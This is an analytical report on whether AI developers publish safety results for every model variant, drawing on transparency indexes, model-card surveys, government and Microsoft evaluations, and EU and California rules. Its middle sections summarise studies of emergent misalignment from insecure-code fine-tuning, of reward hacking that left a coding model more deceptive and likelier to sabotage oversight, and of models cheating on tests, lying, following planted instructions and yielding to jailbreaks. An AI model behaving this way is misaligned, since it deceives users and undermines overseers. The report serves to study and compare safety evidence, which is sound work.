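Even the newer index was out of date. Its sheet on dangerous capabilities uses Grok 4.1, although xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card, with its alignment audit, almost two months before the evidence deadline. xAI may have lost some credit as a result, but the card also reported much worse hijacking scores, so including it could have raised or lowered xAI's grade.

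Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Mistral, xAI and three other companies no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size, architecture, inputs and outputs. If a company doesn't disclose the size of its flagship or how it is built, customers have little basis for judging whether a smaller variant is similar enough for the flagship's results to apply.

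Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 between editions and Mistral's from 55 to 18, and describes these as significant decreases in transparency. But Stanford had also changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them, which explains part of the drop. It can't explain all of it, because IBM and Writer improved under the new rules, IBM to 95.

The share of companies that agreed to Stanford's request for a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral had submitted a report in 2024, but in 2025 Stanford's researchers had to compile the first version of its report from public information, as they did for xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amazon and Meta did submit reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

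In the Future of Life Institute's index, the overall grade is an especially poor guide to safety documentation. Alibaba has a higher overall grade than xAI, but xAI does better on Risk Assessment because it has published results for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba scores higher in other areas, most of all Current Harms, where it has a C- and xAI has an F. Current Harms covers benchmark results and real incidents, and the reviewers criticised xAI over reports that Grok had mass-produced sexual images of minors.

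Risk Assessment counts for only a sixth of the overall score. If xAI had raised its D- in that area to an A, its overall score would have gone from 0.65 to about 1.2, which is still about a D. Information Sharing doesn't help much either, because it covers matters such as system prompts, incident reporting and signing voluntary commitments, not test results in model cards.

The reviewers also praised Alibaba for disclosing more about "misalignment propensity" than its peers. Propensity and capability are separate subjects, so this is consistent with the absence of any dangerous-capability tests for its flagship. Alibaba may have published material on misbehaviour somewhere other than the Qwen reports that have confirmed safety scores.

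Of the seven additional developers, only Mistral appears in both indexes. Z.ai appears only in the Institute's index and Amazon only in Stanford's. Moonshot, Xiaomi, Microsoft and NVIDIA appear in neither, so customers won't find an independent grade of those developers' documentation in either index.

### How a company's score can hide its other models

Suppose two companies each sell a flagship AI model and four smaller ones. Company A publishes safety results for all five, and company B publishes them only for the flagship. Their documents for the flagship are equally good, and an index gives each company 60 out of 100. At both companies, the flagship handles 20% of customers' requests.

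| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Score based on the flagship | 60 | 60 |
| Models with published safety results | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Share of requests handled by a documented model | 100% | 20% |
| Score if every model counted equally | 60 | 12 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that company A's other cards are as good as its first and that a model with no results scores zero. An index could weight the models by use instead, but companies rarely publish usage figures for each version.

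This happened with Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute's sheet credits xAI with testing that model's hacking skills and its knowledge of biology and chemistry. Two days after publishing those results, xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast. A search found no card for Grok 4.1 Fast, though having one would not have changed the grade.

Grok Imagine also had no model card at the time of the audit of image generators, although xAI's main chat model did. The company-level index counted the reported harm from Grok's images against xAI, but it recorded that harm as an incident, so a customer couldn't tell from xAI's grade that the image model lacked a card.

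For several companies, the Institute's sheet records whether the developer released the same version it had tested. This check would be well worth extending to every model a company sells, not just the flagship, because it would give something close to a count of variants without their own results.

### What surveys of model cards count

Chae and colleagues' survey of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face comes closer to counting variants, because each size or edition with its own page can appear separately. About three-quarters of the models had safety-related text. Chae and colleagues found keywords about information security in the documentation for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256, and about harmful bias for 183.

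A single matching word was enough for a model to be counted among the 256, even if the word appeared in one of the general disclaimers described earlier. The count therefore doesn't show that half of all popular models came with tests for weapons-related knowledge.

The amount of safety text in a model card depended mainly on who made the model. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation, so developers don't seem to write fuller documentation for the models that more people use. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain more safety keywords and Qwen's fewer, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's cards each ranged from sparse to fairly full.

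Mamirov and colleagues checked which subjects 100 model cards covered and found a similar imbalance. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, but safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. As with the keyword count, a card can have a safety section without reporting any test results, so the share of cards with safety results is probably even lower.

The surveys differ in what they count, and none covers every variant.

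| Source | What it counts | Unit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Safety keywords | Each of 500 popular open models | 75.2% had safety-related text |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Subjects covered | Each of 100 cards | Safety-critical subjects often in under half |
| *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* | Cards and child-safety content | Each of 14 image and video generators | Only the Sora models had dedicated sections |
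| SemiAnalysis, as reported by Kiến Thức | Published safety results | Each of 857 models from leading Chinese developers | 3.6% had them |
| Staufer and colleagues | Safety tests specific to the agent | Each of 30 agents | Four had them |

The 75.2% and 3.6% figures differ mostly because the first counts any safety-related text, while the second counts results. The models also differ, since SemiAnalysis looked only at Chinese developers and Chae and colleagues included Meta and Google, which write more about safety than most. The true share for the whole industry should lie between the two figures, and the evidence on disclaimers suggests it is well below 75%.

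All these counts miss some important models. A survey of Hugging Face leaves out models available only through a company's own service, such as the main Grok models. A survey of the most popular downloads leaves out lesser-known variants of those models, which are probably the least likely to have their own tests.

### Reasons for thin documentation

None of the seven developers is confirmed to have explained why it left a version without safety results. Four reasons are plausible, and some resemble arguments that xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have made in other contexts.

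One argument is that a small model is too weak to be dangerous. This is reasonable for expert knowledge of biology or chemistry, and xAI had figures to support it when it released Grok Code Fast 1. But that model's hijacking score showed that limited knowledge doesn't make a model safe in other ways. The argument can also stop being true after an update, as it did when DeepSeek's updated V4-Flash overtook the original V4-Pro at exploiting software flaws. A developer who relies on it should at least publish the capability scores that show the model is weak, and repeat the tests after each update.

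Limited staff is a better excuse for some companies than for others. Having experts write and grade tasks on biological weapons is slow and expensive, and a start-up that releases a model every three months can't easily repeat that work for each sibling model. It could reasonably rely on the flagship's results on those tasks if it explained why they should also hold for the sibling.

Automated tests, by contrast, cost little beyond the computing time to run on a second model once a company has a set of harmful requests and a program to grade the answers. Most of the companies here also have ample resources, and Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among the largest in the world.

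Company size doesn't predict openness very well either. Stanford CRFM reports that AI21 Labs, which is far smaller than Meta, rose from fourth to first among the six companies scored in all three editions of its index, while Meta fell from first to fifth. The index covers more than safety testing, but AI21's ranking shows that a small company can produce thorough documentation.

Developers of open-weight models can argue, with some justification, that anyone may test them. Unlike users of an ordinary API, outsiders with the weights can study a model's internal workings, retrain it to see how easily its refusals disappear, and keep testing the same checkpoint after the developer has moved on to a newer one. The results for Kimi K3 and Nemotron show that capable outsiders do test open models.

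But outside tests come too late to inform the decision to release the weights, and a developer can't undo that release. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because the agencies tested it before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed reports that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of their usual evaluations. Their estimate of its overall capability was therefore less precise. A developer doesn't face that problem, because it has full access to its own model before the release.

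Outsiders also choose which models to test, and they have little reason to start with an obscure 4-billion-parameter model in a larger family. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that companies hosting an open model themselves want to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default. Many of those companies lack the skills to check. The tracker found that open models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, so a missed weakness is more likely in the models that depend most on outside testing.

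Releasing weights hasn't made the large open developers especially forthcoming. The five open-weight companies Stanford assessed scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were all in the bottom half. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* describes Meta and DeepSeek as "quite opaque" despite their open models. Researchers can use the weights to measure what a model does, but not to learn what the developer tested, what it found or why it decided to release the model.

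Outside testing also covers closed models. Gray Swan's tracker includes Grok 4.7, the closed model for which a search found no card. iAfrica reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in tests of whether a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. The 50.9% figure may be the best safety figure currently available for Grok 4.7, and it came from outside xAI.

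The last reason is that the developer has run the tests but kept the results private. Z.ai's entry in the Institute's index and Alibaba's statements about Qwen4-Max both fit this description. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the questions and answers from a test on biological weapons could help an attacker, and publishing every successful jailbreak would help people copy them. But Meta's report on Muse Spark shows that a company can avoid both problems by publishing scores and describing its method without the dangerous details, so concern about misuse can't justify withholding a refusal rate.

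Chinese developers have a more specific version of this argument. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's national rules require security assessments before a public service launches, which may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments. A company that has already satisfied a regulator may see little benefit in publishing the same material. However, the institute also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, so a completed filing is weak evidence that anyone tested for them.

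Private tests may still make a model safer, because the developer can fix the problems it finds. But customers and researchers can't check those tests, so they can't tell whether a company tested every model in a family or only the flagship.

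## Do safety results for one version hold for another?

Safety results for one version are fairly good evidence about the dangerous skills of a weaker version in the same family, but much poorer evidence about whether it lies, refuses harmful requests or resists attack. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large differences between some versions in the same family and almost none between others. Resellers, governments and non-profits have tested some versions that developers documented badly, but they seldom run the same tests on a whole family.

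### The argument for inheriting an assessment

A developer that relies on version A's safety results for version B usually leaves its reasoning unstated. It tested A and found the risk acceptable, and it reasons that B is no riskier because B is similar to A or weaker. In the invented Heron family, A is the flagship, Heron Max, and B is Heron Fast.

The argument works best for dual-use capabilities. If Max can't help someone exploit a software flaw even with its safeguards off, and Fast is worse at hacking, then Fast can't help either. But the developer has to show that Fast is worse at hacking, and its size or price isn't enough evidence.

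A model can be much weaker than its relative in one skill and almost as good in another. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured two closely related OpenAI models when it evaluated DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 71% of a set of hard hacking challenges and GPT-5.4 mini solved 32%, but on expert-level science problems they scored 79% and 74%.

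Two versions can also score similarly on a general test but differ on a test of dangerous capabilities. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reports that DeepSeek's R1 scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and the updated R1-0528 scored 89.0%. On the hacking test CyBench, the score more than doubled, from 16.7% for R1 to 35.5% for R1-0528.

The argument is weaker for propensities and resistance to misuse. Being less capable doesn't make a model more honest or harder to manipulate, as Grok Code Fast 1's lying rate showed.

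Willingness can easily outweigh ability. Suppose Heron Max refuses 98% of dangerous questions and gives a useful answer to 60% of the rest. Heron Fast knows less, so only half its answers are useful, but it refuses just 80% of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, an attacker would get 12 useful answers from Max and 100 from Fast. (This assumes that refusals don't depend on whether the model knows the answer.)

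Whether Max's safety result holds for Fast therefore depends on why the developer judged Max acceptable. If Max lacked the dangerous skill even with its safeguards off, the finding also holds for Fast, as long as Fast is less capable. If Max had the skill and the developer relied on refusals, as Meta did for Muse Spark in biology and chemistry, Fast needs its own refusal tests.

### Updates, compression, distillation and reasoning

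Security did not consistently improve with hacking skill in DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI ran the same evaluation on three of them, and hacking skill rose from R1 to R1-0528 and again with V3.1, which scored 40.0% on CyBench. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* identifies R1-0528, the middle release, as the most secure of the three, so a customer who moved from it to V3.1 got a somewhat more capable model that was easier to attack.

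The evidence on compression is more reassuring, at least for capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an 8-bit version of the model, which CAISI chose because Z.ai seems to serve it to users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, to check that compression hadn't significantly reduced performance.

CAISI didn't report the same check for safety. It ran the refusal and hijacking tests on the 8-bit version but not the original, so its results can't show whether compression changed either behaviour. The compression experiment in the first section suggests that any change at 8 bits would be modest, but that a 4-bit version could be much less safe.

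The evidence on distilled models is thinner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding by Cloud and colleagues that misalignment can pass from one model to another through distillation. A small model may therefore pick up a fault from its teacher as well as lose the protections it started with. A developer could rely on the teacher's safety results only if good behaviour passed on equally well, which the finding doesn't show.

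Concordia AI, an organisation that monitors AI risk, has compared reasoning models with other models on a larger scale. It tracks models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that reasoning models were far more capable than non-reasoning ones but about equally safe. Concordia AI doesn't consider this good news, since a more capable model that is no better at refusing can do more harm when it complies.

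Concordia AI compares groups of models, not two modes of one model. An average can hide changes in opposite directions, such as those between Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Meta's Contemplating mode also scored lower for honesty than Muse Spark alone, although the mode's system prompt may have been the cause. Readers cannot use the average to predict how reasoning will affect the next model.

### Emergent misalignment

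Fine-tuning can change more than the behaviour it targets. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code could also make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate was 20% on a set of eight questions, but the researchers had picked those afterwards to showcase interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate.

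They also ran two controls. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the data presented as educational. The flaws alone therefore weren't enough, and apparently it also mattered that the model was giving them to someone who hadn't asked for them. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's coding models.

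Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, most of them siblings from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, using 5,400 examples each time. Each resulting model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, which gave 720 samples per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

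Asked what the speaker would do after a friend's betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code and an armed revenge killing when it had been trained on insecure code.

The table shows how many points lower each model scored after insecure code than after secure code. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run | Clear effect in both runs |
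|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34* | 2.29 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99* | 2.06 | No |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34* | 1.00 | No |
| Seven other models | 4–120 | – | – | No |

Emergent misalignment barely affected most of the open models, and its effect varied a lot within families. Qwen3-235B showed it in both runs, the 30-billion-parameter base model in one, and the 30-billion chat model and the 4-billion model in neither. DeepSeek-V3.1's average drop was about twice that of its base version, which has the same number of parameters.

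Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the drop in score. They suggest a threshold of about 200 billion parameters. The correlation seems real, but the evidence for the threshold is weaker. Only four of the models had that many parameters. One is GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, and another is DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which showed a clear effect in only one run. Llama-3.1-70B, well below the threshold, had a bigger drop in its second run than Qwen3-235B had in either of its runs.

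Other work on Qwen suggests that the kind of training data matters at least as much as model size. Chua and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training it on bad medical advice. The 8-billion-parameter model had a rate of 0–9% after training on similar medical data. Taylor and colleagues trained both sizes to cheat on tasks and found that emergent misalignment was weak or absent.

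Dickson and colleagues found the opposite trend among models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with larger ones less misaligned, but their sample was too small to rule out chance. Turner and colleagues got 40% misalignment from a model with 14 billion parameters, so small size doesn't prevent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein switched the data from code to reckless medical advice, all 12 of their open models became misaligned. This is partly to be expected, because their test questions are about safety and harm, which the medical data directly concerns.

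Developers also can't safely infer one propensity from another. Llama-3.1-8B showed no general misalignment after training on insecure code, but it became less truthful in both runs. Both measures got worse in only five of the 15 cases where at least one did.

Developers that test a near-final checkpoint, as xAI did for Grok 4 Fast, can miss damage that appears after the test. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task after eight steps of training, with no significant loss of alignment, but by step 40 it was the worst-affected model in the study. The results of an accurate safety test at step eight would have been badly wrong for the finished model. Few real training runs change a model this abruptly, but a developer would have to test the final checkpoint to rule out such a change in its own run.

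### Why ordinary coding models may be different

These experiments used deliberately harmful data, which no developer would knowingly use to build a coding product. Training on secure code, the control condition, didn't cause emergent misalignment, so the results don't show that training a model to write good software makes it malicious.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much bad training data it takes to misalign a model. They mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 examples. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. A developer that filters its coding data even moderately well should stay far below 75% insecure code.

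The damage was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned model's rate to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Coding models are usually trained on more than a single narrow dataset, so later training could undo some of the harm from earlier training. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

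In the experiment most relevant to a coding product, researchers trained a model to cheat on real coding problems to earn its reward, which is known as reward hacking. The model scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, so it hadn't become broadly malicious. But it became more deceptive, made up more facts, and was more likely to sabotage oversight.

A developer could accidentally make a coding model dishonest if its automated checks accept code that games the tests. In ordinary training, this kind of reward hacking is a more plausible cause of dishonesty than insecure code. The developers of the Grok, Qwen and Muse coding models don't publish enough about their training to show whether this happened to any of those models. The choice of evaluations also matters, because a developer that ran only the main one would have missed the deception.

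Even benign fine-tuning can make a model less safe. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding by Rim and colleagues that it increased harmful responses by 6.51% in dense models. The effect is small compared with emergent misalignment, but it comes from the kind of training that developers actually do, so it is a better reason to retest a specialised model than the more dramatic experiments are.

### What Microsoft found when it tested Grok

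Microsoft tests the models it sells directly through Azure, and it has published unfavourable findings about three versions of Grok. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) describes the model as "less aligned" than others in the same programme, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft makes money selling the model, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

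Microsoft calls the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast "less safe". It found a higher risk of hateful, sexual and violent content and of content glorifying self-harm, and "significantly higher jailbreak success rates" than for other models. It requires customers to add safety instructions and Microsoft's own content filter, but warns that these will probably not remove all the risks.

The finding for the reasoning mode is harder to interpret. On that mode's page, Microsoft reports it for "Grok-4.1", without "Fast". The sentence is otherwise almost identical to the one about Grok 4. Microsoft also advises customers to switch to the reasoning variant for deeper analysis, which is the variant the page already describes. Some of the text clearly came from pages for other versions, so the safety finding may have too. It could describe a separate test of the reasoning mode, a test of standard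 Grok 4.1, or one result applied to both.

If Microsoft did test all three versions, its findings give some support for applying one version's safety results to another. A customer who saw the bad result for Grok 4 and expected similar problems in Grok 4.1 Fast would have been right. That is a good reason to be cautious about an untested version of a model with known weaknesses. Good results are a less reliable guide to other versions, because a single bad change in training can introduce new problems.

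Microsoft's deployment of Grok 4.1 includes a safety prompt that customers can't disable. Microsoft doesn't say whether it used that prompt in its tests. Its results may therefore understate the model's safety on Azure, if the prompt was off, or overstate its safety on xAI's API, if the prompt was on.

### What government testers covered

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have tested several Chinese models. The table lists the exact versions because the evaluations differed in scope.

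| Version | Published | Safety tests | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Hijacking and jailbreaks | DeepSeek's own app and filter |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | None, apart from political censorship | Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, maximum reasoning | May 2026 | None (capability and cost only) | V4-Flash and lower reasoning settings |
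| GLM-5.2, 8-bit version | July 2026 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, and refusals in biology and hacking | Z.ai's own API |
| DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 | July 2026, as comparisons for GLM-5.2 | Some of the same tests | The developers' own services |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | Whether safeguards stopped offensive hacking | Biology and general jailbreak tests |

Even R1-0528, the most secure of the three 2025 DeepSeek models tested, had poor results. According to NIST, agents built on it were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

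TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using DeepSeek's API. That is the right test for a company that hosts the weights itself, but its findings don't describe DeepSeek's app, where DeepSeek's filter made a large difference to R1's results.

The later comparison with US models has a related problem, because CAISI doesn't separate the effect of filters from differences between the models. In the GLM-5.2 safety tests, it left the American models' publicly available filters on but added none to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. This matches how people use downloaded models, but it means that some of the difference in results comes from the filters.

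CAISI's evaluations also have a political side. The US government directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to read the numbers and not just the headlines. CAISI has also published favourable results, finding that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and that the model was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

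Results can also differ widely for a single version. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests sent as single messages, but it refused none of the ten agent tasks CAISI gave it, which involved building working exploits. The agent tasks had no openly malicious purpose, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, if a refusal score from one setting doesn't hold for the same model in another, it is even weaker evidence about a different version.

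The same assessment helps fill a gap in the earlier table of other developers. CAISI reports that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking capability, agent security or safeguards. A government review is better evidence of this than one web search, though CAISI doesn't list where it looked.

The tests of Moonshot's models barely overlap. K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so an English test would have missed most of the censorship. K2.6 appeared in the comparison with GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

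In one test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. These results help readers judge K3's hacking skill, but not whether Moonshot's models have become better at refusing harmful requests since K2 Thinking.

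The gap is even larger for V4-Flash. CAISI's May evaluation covers only the preview of V4-Pro, and the updated V4-Flash has since surpassed that preview at exploiting software flaws.

### What non-profit monitors can and can't show

The trends for model families in Concordia AI's summary vary too much to support a general rule about whether safety results carry over between versions. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk scores in all four areas. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax in hacking, biology and chemistry rose at first and then fell, while Grok's score for loss of control rose sharply. An older result would have been a decent guide to a new Claude model, but would have understated the loss-of-control risk of a new Grok.

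Claude and GPT were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks. Developers that repeat effective safety training for every release probably produce models with more similar safety behaviour, which would make it more reasonable to apply one version's results to another. But outsiders can learn that a family is consistent only by testing many of its members. Concordia AI's summary doesn't list the exact versions behind each trend, so a customer can't tell whether a trend covers a particular small or fast model.

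The Future of Life Institute is more precise about versions, and its evidence shows how easily one model can be substituted for a related one. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), a document from an earlier edition of the institute's index, lists safety scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The second column of model names comes from *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the same edition.

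| Developer | Version with a safety score | Score | Version examined for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-4 0709 | 0.40 | Grok-4 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.48 | R1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5-Air-FP8 | 0.55 | GLM-4.6 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, 8-bit | 0.71 | Llama 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct 2507, 8-bit | 0.79 | Qwen3-Max |

For Z.ai and Alibaba, the two columns describe different models. A reader who combined them would pair the safety behaviour of a compressed open model with the dangerous-capability record of a newer or larger related model. The mismatch is understandable, because the Institute had to use the scores Stanford had available, but combining the columns relies on the same inference a developer makes when it applies one version's assessment to another.

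Grok 4 had the lowest score of the eight companies' models, which agrees with Microsoft's finding. The "0709" refers to Grok 4's launch date, so the score may be for a different configuration from the one described in xAI's August card.

Developers could settle some of these questions, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to the Institute's 2026 survey. The Institute's reviewers had to rely on public information for those four companies and couldn't check whether any had privately tested the siblings of the models in the index.

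## What do laws, codes and company policies require for a new version?

None of the rules whose text is confirmed requires a separate public safety report for every variant. California's law comes closest, because it requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but each developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial. The EU's Code of Practice has more precise triggers, but it requires a safety report only for the riskiest models, and the full text goes to a regulator.

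The table compares the rules, with "unresolved" used as before.

| Rule | Models covered | What triggers a new document | Public | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | All general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | A new model, or a change that makes its documentation out of date | No | Unresolved |
| EU Code, safety chapter | General-purpose models with systemic risk | A new model, or a change that materially undermines the case for its safety | A summary, where necessary | Before release, for new models and deliberate changes |
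| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A new or "substantially modified" model | Yes | At or before release |
| Meta's framework | Meta's "Frontier AI" | A new model, or an update that meets one of several conditions | Yes | "In a timely manner" |
| xAI's framework | xAI's frontier models | No firm trigger for an updated version | Not promised in the framework | None for an updated version |
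| Seoul commitments | The most advanced models, as Meta applied them | None confirmed | Yes, in general terms | None confirmed |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, China's filing rules | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |

### The EU's documentation form and safety report

The EU's AI Act places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". This means large-scale risks specific to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The Code of Practice describes how to meet both sets of duties. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show compliance, but it is not conclusive proof.

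Under the Code's transparency chapter, which covers the lighter duties, signatories promise to keep current documentation for every model and can use a standard form, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The law firm AKD notes in its *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they meet certain conditions. The documentation goes to the EU's AI Office and to companies that build the model into their own products.

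Those companies can also ask for more than the form contains if they explain why they need it. The signatory normally has 14 days to answer, according to Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A business building on a fast or coding variant could ask this way about the version it is buying. Members of the public cannot make these requests. The form also does not replace a safety report, as DeepSeek's similar V4 document shows.

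The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the heavier duties. A signatory must fully assess a model and write a "Model Report" before placing the model on the EU market. "Model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions.

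The report must describe the versions on the market, explain how their risks and safeguards differ, and compare their test scores, which amounts to a shared assessment. A developer may combine several models in one report only if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities through further training, additional tools or more computation at the time of use. Those three causes correspond almost exactly to coding models, agent products and high-effort reasoning modes. The chapter's glossary doesn't define "materially", so a developer still has to decide how large a change requires an update.

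The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. After a serious incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due for release in less than a month, or the model qualifies for the exemption described below. Each update needs a changelog, a version number and a date. The July revision of the Grok 4.5 card did not include all three.

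The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model reaches the market. It can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if it gets an interim report and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. A missing public card is therefore weak evidence that a developer has broken the Code, because the AI Office may have an unpublished report.

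### When a sibling counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The Code formalizes the inherited assessment. If a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk, such as hacking, it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the six-monthly updates aren't required either. The Code also doesn't require a public summary for a similarly safe model.

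Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for the new model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on short, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no known differences, such as in design, propensities or safeguards, that the developer could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

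The second condition handles dangerous capabilities well because it requires a measurement. The third is much weaker, because a developer that never tested a sibling for lying might know of no difference in how often it lies. The Code asks for a wide safety margin where information is missing, but a margin is hard to apply to a propensity that nobody has measured.

Grok Code Fast 1 scored lower than Grok 4 on hacking and virology, so it would probably have met the second condition for those risks. But xAI's tests also showed that it lied more and was far easier to hijack, which would have given xAI a reason to deny it the exemption, at least for loss of control. If xAI had skipped those tests, the exemption would have been easier to claim.

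The conditions for the reference model also leave a gap. The model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. Grok 3, for which Nolan found no published safety results, could meet the date condition if xAI offered it in the EU. A newer model could then in principle gain its status by comparison with a model that has no public assessment. The gap should matter less over time, since few new models will be as weak as those from early 2025, though a new small model might be.

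A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it was riskier than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. This provision does not require the developer to take the sibling off sale in the meantime.

### Who signed, and what has happened since

Of the five developers most relevant here, only Mistral has signed the whole Code. On 31 July 2025, Reuters reported that xAI would sign one chapter (*Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), and in September 2026 the European Commission's list of signatories still showed only that chapter for xAI. Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

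Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and NVIDIA aren't on the list of signatories, though the Commission warns that new signatures can take time to appear. Amazon and Microsoft have signed.

Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the AI Act and demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright, because it didn't sign those chapters. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines.

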